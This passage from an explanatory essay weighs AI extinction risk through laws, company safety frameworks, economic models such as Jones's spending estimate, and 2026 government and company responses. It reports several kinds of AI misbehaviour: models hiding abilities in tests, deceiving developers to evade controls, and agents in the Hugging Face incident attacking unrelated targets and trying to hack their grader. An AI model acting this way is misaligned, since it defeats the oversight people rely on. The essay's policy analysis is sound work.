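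The UN panel's need for agreement may also have mattered, because its report represents a broad consensus among members from every region, and a claim that divides experts is less likely to be included in such a report. Members could speak more freely for themselves. In a United Nations press release (2026), the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "on its own".

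The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, so the panel had to leave out some of the ways AI might kill very large numbers of people, however strong the evidence for them.

### Laws, a national register and company frameworks

Laws and company policies need definitions so that people know when to act. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The UK's National Risk Register covers emergencies of every kind, from floods to terrorism.

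Companies have their own frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, including OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Document | Worst outcome it defines | Threshold | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk, including from a model that evades control | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | None |
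| EU code of practice (2025) | Systemic risk, including loss of control | No death toll | None fixed, but developers estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk |
| UK National Risk Register (2023 edition) | Catastrophic impact | Over 1,000 deaths in the UK | Five years, or two for deliberate attacks |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None |
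| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Severe harm, including from models that undermine human control | Levels of AI capability, with no death toll | None |

Most of these numbers are minimums, so they can be far below the death toll of extinction and still include it. SB 53 doesn't name extinction but covers it, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill more than 50 people. A low threshold also makes the law more useful, because developers have to plan for an AI system that might kill a hundred people as well as for one that might kill billions. But the law's definition gives a company no reason to treat the risk of billions of deaths as worse than the risk of a hundred.

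The UK register's top level has the same effect. The 2023 edition's worst-case pandemic would kill up to 840,000 people in Britain, but it gets the same impact score as a disaster that kills 1,001. Officials also score only a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which excludes highly unlikely versions. If they consider extinction from AI highly unlikely, they leave it out, however bad it would be. In any case, that edition listed AI as a chronic, or slow-moving, risk, and it did not place chronic risks on its main matrix.

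Gradual disempowerment fits these definitions even less well than sudden extinction does. SB 53 requires a single incident, which may never occur if firms replace their workers over 30 years and voters lose their influence. If everyone stayed healthy and property kept its value, people could permanently lose control of civilization without crossing any numerical threshold in the table.

### What one company can control

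A company's framework covers only that company's models. This makes sense, because a developer can test its own systems and withhold them, but it divides a shared danger into parts that may each look small. If ten companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6%.

Competition adds to the problem, since each company's risk depends on what its rivals do. Saeri and colleagues discuss how self-regulation may fail, citing a 2026 *Time* report that Anthropic had dropped its "flagship safety pledge". A framework that describes a company's risks accurately when it is published can therefore become less reliable as competition intensifies.

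The companies also choose their own thresholds, with no common standard for judging whether one is too lenient. The United Nations panel notes that developers have begun to hold back models that exceed these thresholds, but that nobody has standardized the tests and no outside party checks the results.

### Warning signs in place of the outcome

Company frameworks mostly track what AI systems can do, since a company cannot test for human extinction. OpenAI's framework prioritizes dangers that meet several criteria, including being plausible and measurable. One of its highest thresholds is for AI that improves AI. A model would cross it if, for example, it let the company advance its models by a full generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months.

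Anthropic's policy in 2025 set one of its thresholds at a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The threshold matters because such a system might bring an intelligence explosion closer, not because automating the job would itself cause deaths.

Other industries do the same. Nuclear regulators, for example, limit the chance of damage to a reactor's core, which would happen before any radiation reached a town. They can estimate this chance from data on pumps, valves and past faults, and they know fairly well how a damaged core could lead to a release. AI developers know much less about how their warning signs relate to the final harm. If a model hid its abilities during tests, or became dangerous in some other way, the company might see no warning sign.

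A table of thresholds for hacking, biology and automated research looks like a list of technical problems, even if its writers included each item because they feared for humanity's survival. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, explicitly counted existential risk as part of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It still covers AI that could improve itself without human help, so the change in wording doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had become less worried about existential risk.

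### Loss of control as a core category

The strongest evidence against the claim that these documents push the danger to the edge comes from the EU code. It names four risks that every developer who signs it must assess for its most advanced models:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources that Bostrom and Carlsmith also discuss, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking. Under the code, harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse can also make a risk systemic. A developer that tests for hacking but postpones testing for loss of control does not comply with the code.

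SB 53 likewise counts a model evading its developer's or user's control as a cause of catastrophic risk. Developers must report certain incidents to the state, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. These rules address behaviour that has already appeared in milder forms, so they do not depend on forecasts for 2100.

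In 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. In the Delphi study, experts gave the highest chance of a catastrophic outcome to dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception, AI development and self-proliferation. Even if companies and governments took practical and affordable precautions, the experts still put the chance of such an outcome by 2030 at 12% for dangerous capabilities and 9% for misaligned AI.

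However, all these categories also include events far less serious than extinction. A company could meet its duties under SB 53 by planning for a rogue system that causes a billion dollars of damage, without considering what would happen if that system could run its own power stations and no longer needed people. The experts' 9% for misaligned AI also includes financial losses and damage to democracy, and the study did not measure how much of it was the risk of extinction.

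## How much weight an uncertain extinction risk should have in decisions

A developer can plan for a rogue AI system that does a billion dollars of damage. The same system might also kill everyone, and how much more the developer should do because of that depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody knows, and on how people should make decisions without knowing it.

### Why a small chance can matter a great deal

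The simplest argument uses expected deaths, which are the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability. A 1% chance that all 8 billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than ten times the recorded death toll of Covid-19. Counting only people now alive is enough to make a 1% risk one of the largest dangers any government faces, and someone who also counts the 500 trillion future people in Carl Sagan's calculation will give it far more weight.

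Extinction is also irreversible, so a government that wrongly permits a lethal technology cannot correct its mistake later, as it could if it had wrongly delayed a safe one. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modelled this and found that slower adoption of a powerful technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. Their result is easier to defend than a blanket rule against anything that might be disastrous, because such a rule could forbid both adopting a technology and going without it. A ban on AI, for example, might leave people without a vaccine that AI would have designed in time for the next plague.

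Finally, nobody could learn from an extinction. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the cause. Regulators who want to prevent extinction have to act on near misses and theory, which is weaker evidence than they usually demand. Not every frightening theory deserves action, though. Some people feared that particle colliders would destroy the Earth. Physicists could answer that cosmic rays had produced more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying it, but there is no comparable natural record for AI.

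### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones puts a dollar value on the risk, counting only people now alive. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP, mainly by limiting their economic activity.

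The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and money might remove only part of it. Jones therefore assumes that the risk falls as spending rises, with diminishing returns:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here *x* is the share of GDP that people spend on safety each year, δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. In his baseline, there is a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

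| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The average justified spending was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was justified in about 65% of the runs, and no spending was justified in a third, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

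These percentages are hard to reconcile with the $10 million they start from. In the baseline, each American would give up about $13,400 a year for ten years, or $134,000 in all, to lower the chance of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The model seems to compare ten years of spending with the value of a single year's consumption, which understates the cost of safety about tenfold. Without that error, the baseline would justify no spending, since spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 for a reduction in risk worth $25,000.

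Jones's simpler argument still holds, but it depends almost entirely on how much spending on safety would reduce the risk. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American $8,500, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. If the risk is over 10% within a decade, as Hubinger estimates, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough. The AI researchers' median answer implied a 0.5–2.5% chance of extinction with no time limit. Spread evenly over a century, that is 0.05–0.25% per decade. The programme would then have to remove about a third of the risk at the upper end, and at the lower end even removing all of it would not justify the cost.

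Nobody has good data on how well measures to reduce the risk work, but the first ones probably achieve much more for their cost than Jones assumes. A smaller programme costing 0.1% of GDP would need to lower the risk by only 0.0085 points to justify its cost. Using a separate model, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year even at LeCun's low estimate of the danger, which they put at about 1%. But their figure assumes the money would guarantee a good outcome, which nobody knows how to do.

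### Pascal's mugging

If the stakes are high enough, even a tiny probability can determine the result of an expected value calculation. Suppose a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to create a trillion happy lives in return. You think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, so the expected benefit is a thousand happy lives. If you lower the probability, he can promise more lives. Someone who always maximizes expected value would have to hand over the wallet to anyone who promises enough. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007.

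Arguments that multiply a minute chance by 10⁵⁸ future people have the same flaw. But a probability of 1% to 10% is not minute, and few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. The comparison with a mugger also fails for catastrophes that would spare most people. The LEAP experts estimated a 10% chance that, under rapid AI progress, a disaster this century will kill at least a tenth of humanity. If they are right, an average person has at least a 1% chance of dying in it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of such disasters to AI under rapid progress, and roughly 30% under slow progress.

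The objection about tiny probabilities applies more to small contributions than to national policy. A government that could reduce the risk from 5% to 4% is not relying on a tiny probability, but someone who donates $100 to a safety charity may be, because the chance that the donation prevents extinction is minute. A single vote in a large election also has a minute chance of changing the result, which is one reason to judge such efforts by what all the contributors can achieve together.

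### Discounting estimates that nobody can check

A sceptic can also say that the 1% and the 10% are themselves inventions. Estimates from people with no record of accurate long-range forecasts surely deserve a discount, but the discount has to be enormous to make the danger disappear. Suppose you hear an estimate of 10% and think there is only one chance in ten that the reasoning behind it is sound. If it is not sound, you would put the risk at 0.01%. Your own estimate should then be

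0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.01% ≈ 1%

Very low estimates have no track record either, so a confident estimate of 0.001% should get less weight too. Someone who gives equal weight to 10% and 0.001% ends up at about 5%, because almost all of the average comes from the higher figure.

This arithmetic could make us vulnerable to the mugger again, since anyone could raise the average by announcing a frightening number. The one chance in ten therefore has to come from examining the argument, not from politeness to the person making it. The case for AI risk holds up better under examination than a stranger's claim to have magic powers, because people can check parts of it, such as whether AI agents break into networks nobody asked them to attack. There is much less evidence for the later steps, from a loss of control to everyone's death, so they should be discounted more.

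### Thorstad on the value of the future

Thorstad, who criticised the argument from instrumental convergence, has also challenged the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. People who make this claim often believe that the risk is high. He points out that if the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long anyway, so preventing extinction now is less valuable.

Suppose every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is then

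(1 − *r*) / *r*

If *r* is 20%, humanity can expect four centuries, and halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5. If *r* is 1%, humanity can expect 99 centuries, and the same reduction raises that to 99.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, and removing this century's risk completely would raise the gain to only one century.

Astronomical estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk assume that the danger is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk fell to 1 in 100,000 per century after this one, halving a 20% risk today would add 10,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad finds little reason to believe that the risk will fall so far. Some people expect a friendly superintelligence to protect humanity from every later danger, but that is a lot to assume when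 nobody yet knows how to align one.

His argument greatly weakens the claim that preventing extinction outweighs every other good cause, but it weakens the case for protecting people now alive much less. Half a century of human life is worth a great deal, and 80 million expected deaths are just as bad even if humanity would have died out a few centuries later anyway.

### The cost of delay and of control

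Delaying AI could also lead to deaths if AI would have saved lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only deaths among people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for someone who accepts Christiano's 15% chance of losing control within three years, but impossible for someone who thinks the total risk is 0.1%.

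In slides on an earlier model, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be acceptable if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The acceptable risk is 33% if each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. It falls to 2% or less if each doubling adds less than the one before, as Jones thinks likely for people who already own a lot. But if AI also halved death rates, people would accept a 25% risk even in the second case, because they care about avoiding death equally whether the cause is cancer or AI.

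The 25% figure depends heavily on counting only people alive today. The calculation treats extinction as 8 billion separate deaths and gives no weight to later generations or to anyone's wish that humanity should continue. It also assumes that people must choose between taking the risk now and never having the technology. If they could have the same cures ten years later at a tenth of the risk, many would wait, though a patient with a year to live might not.

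Measures against extinction could also concentrate power. A ban on dangerous AI might require inspectors in every large data centre, and licences might leave the best systems in the hands of two or three companies. An authoritarian government would find both useful. LEAP's median expert put the chance of two of the eight largest democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25% if AI progresses rapidly. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever, so anyone who designs controls on AI also has to consider who will oversee the inspectors.

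### Shared precautions and triggers

People who disagree about extinction risk can still agree on measures that also prevent smaller disasters. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs an argument that such measures would be nearly enough. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human frailty, such as carelessness. Since there are already good reasons to reduce that frailty, the argument concludes that scenarios of superintelligence and takeover don't need much funding.

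Precautions against ordinary harms can also reduce extinction risk, but those harms may not justify enough protection. A company that isolates its AI agents from the internet protects itself against both an embarrassing hack and an escape by the agents. If a hack would cost it $1 billion and has a 10% chance of happening, the company has a reason to spend up to $100 million on preventing it. It has no commercial reason to spend more for the sake of 8 billion other people. Some work, such as finding out whether a system far more intelligent than its testers is only pretending to be harmless, also has little use except in the extreme case.

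Triggers can fill part of this gap. Governments or companies agree in advance to take a stronger measure if a particular event occurs. For example, if a model breaks out of an isolated network, its developer must stop training until outside inspectors have confirmed that the problem is fixed. Sceptics can easily accept this because they expect the trigger never to go off, and worried people don't have to fully convince them of the risk first.

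The plan fails if no warning comes before the disaster. LEAP's experts put the chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050 at 62%. If one occurred, they thought there was a one in four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives only about a 16% chance of such a warning by 2031, roughly the same as Christiano's estimate of the chance of losing control by 2029. Anyone who shares his estimate should therefore set triggers at much milder events, or at what models can do in tests.

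A warning can also come too late to act on. Amodei says he changed his mind about slowing down partly because of the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet. Legislators often need longer than that to pass a law. Governments can move faster when they already have the power to act, as the United States did on 12 June 2026 when it suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

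### Governments in late 2026

After the staff warnings of September, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns that AI might lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He was worried about losing the race with China, which he thought the United States was leading by about a year. In the same week, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that members of Congress had proposed new rules and the European Union had called for global ones.

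Competition with China is a serious reason not to slow down alone, but people can accept that reason and still think there is some risk of extinction. If American companies really are a year ahead, they could spend several months on safety and keep their lead, provided that China did not catch up by copying or stealing their work. An agreement with China could allow more time for safety work. Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a channel for talks about AI's risks and benefits at their Washington summit in late September, but analysts told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that rivalry made substantial cooperation unlikely anytime soon.

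On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. These are mostly the shared precautions described above, since they would help against both ordinary hacking and a loss of control. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

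China's position also shifted, at least in its official publications. In September Beijing dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering", according to a Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). However, the newspaper's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. Then in mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the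 journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But a day later, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the only specific one, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule would help against an accidental war, but not against a system that escaped from a company's research network.

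### Companies and their unreleased models

Anthropic and OpenAI face the choice more directly because they already have the models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills (2026) that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. A third option is to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell access only to limited products built on them.

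Keeping a model internal would stop outsiders from misusing it, but would do much less to prevent a loss of control. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the most shocking incidents, including the Hugging Face hack. The company would still use the model for research, perhaps including research on its successor, and would have an ability that nobody outside could match or inspect. Keeping the model internal would therefore concentrate power further while leaving much of the extinction risk in place. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

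At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would slow the development of the most advanced models more generally. Anthropic had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that people would lose great benefits.

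He also objects to treating the danger as "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability, since the choices of developers and governments can change it. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that takes 1% or 10% as given, but if the risk depends on those choices, their quality matters more. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Without a law or an agreed trigger, executives with a great deal of money at stake would have to make that judgement themselves. Several employees of leading AI companies told Mills that they felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.
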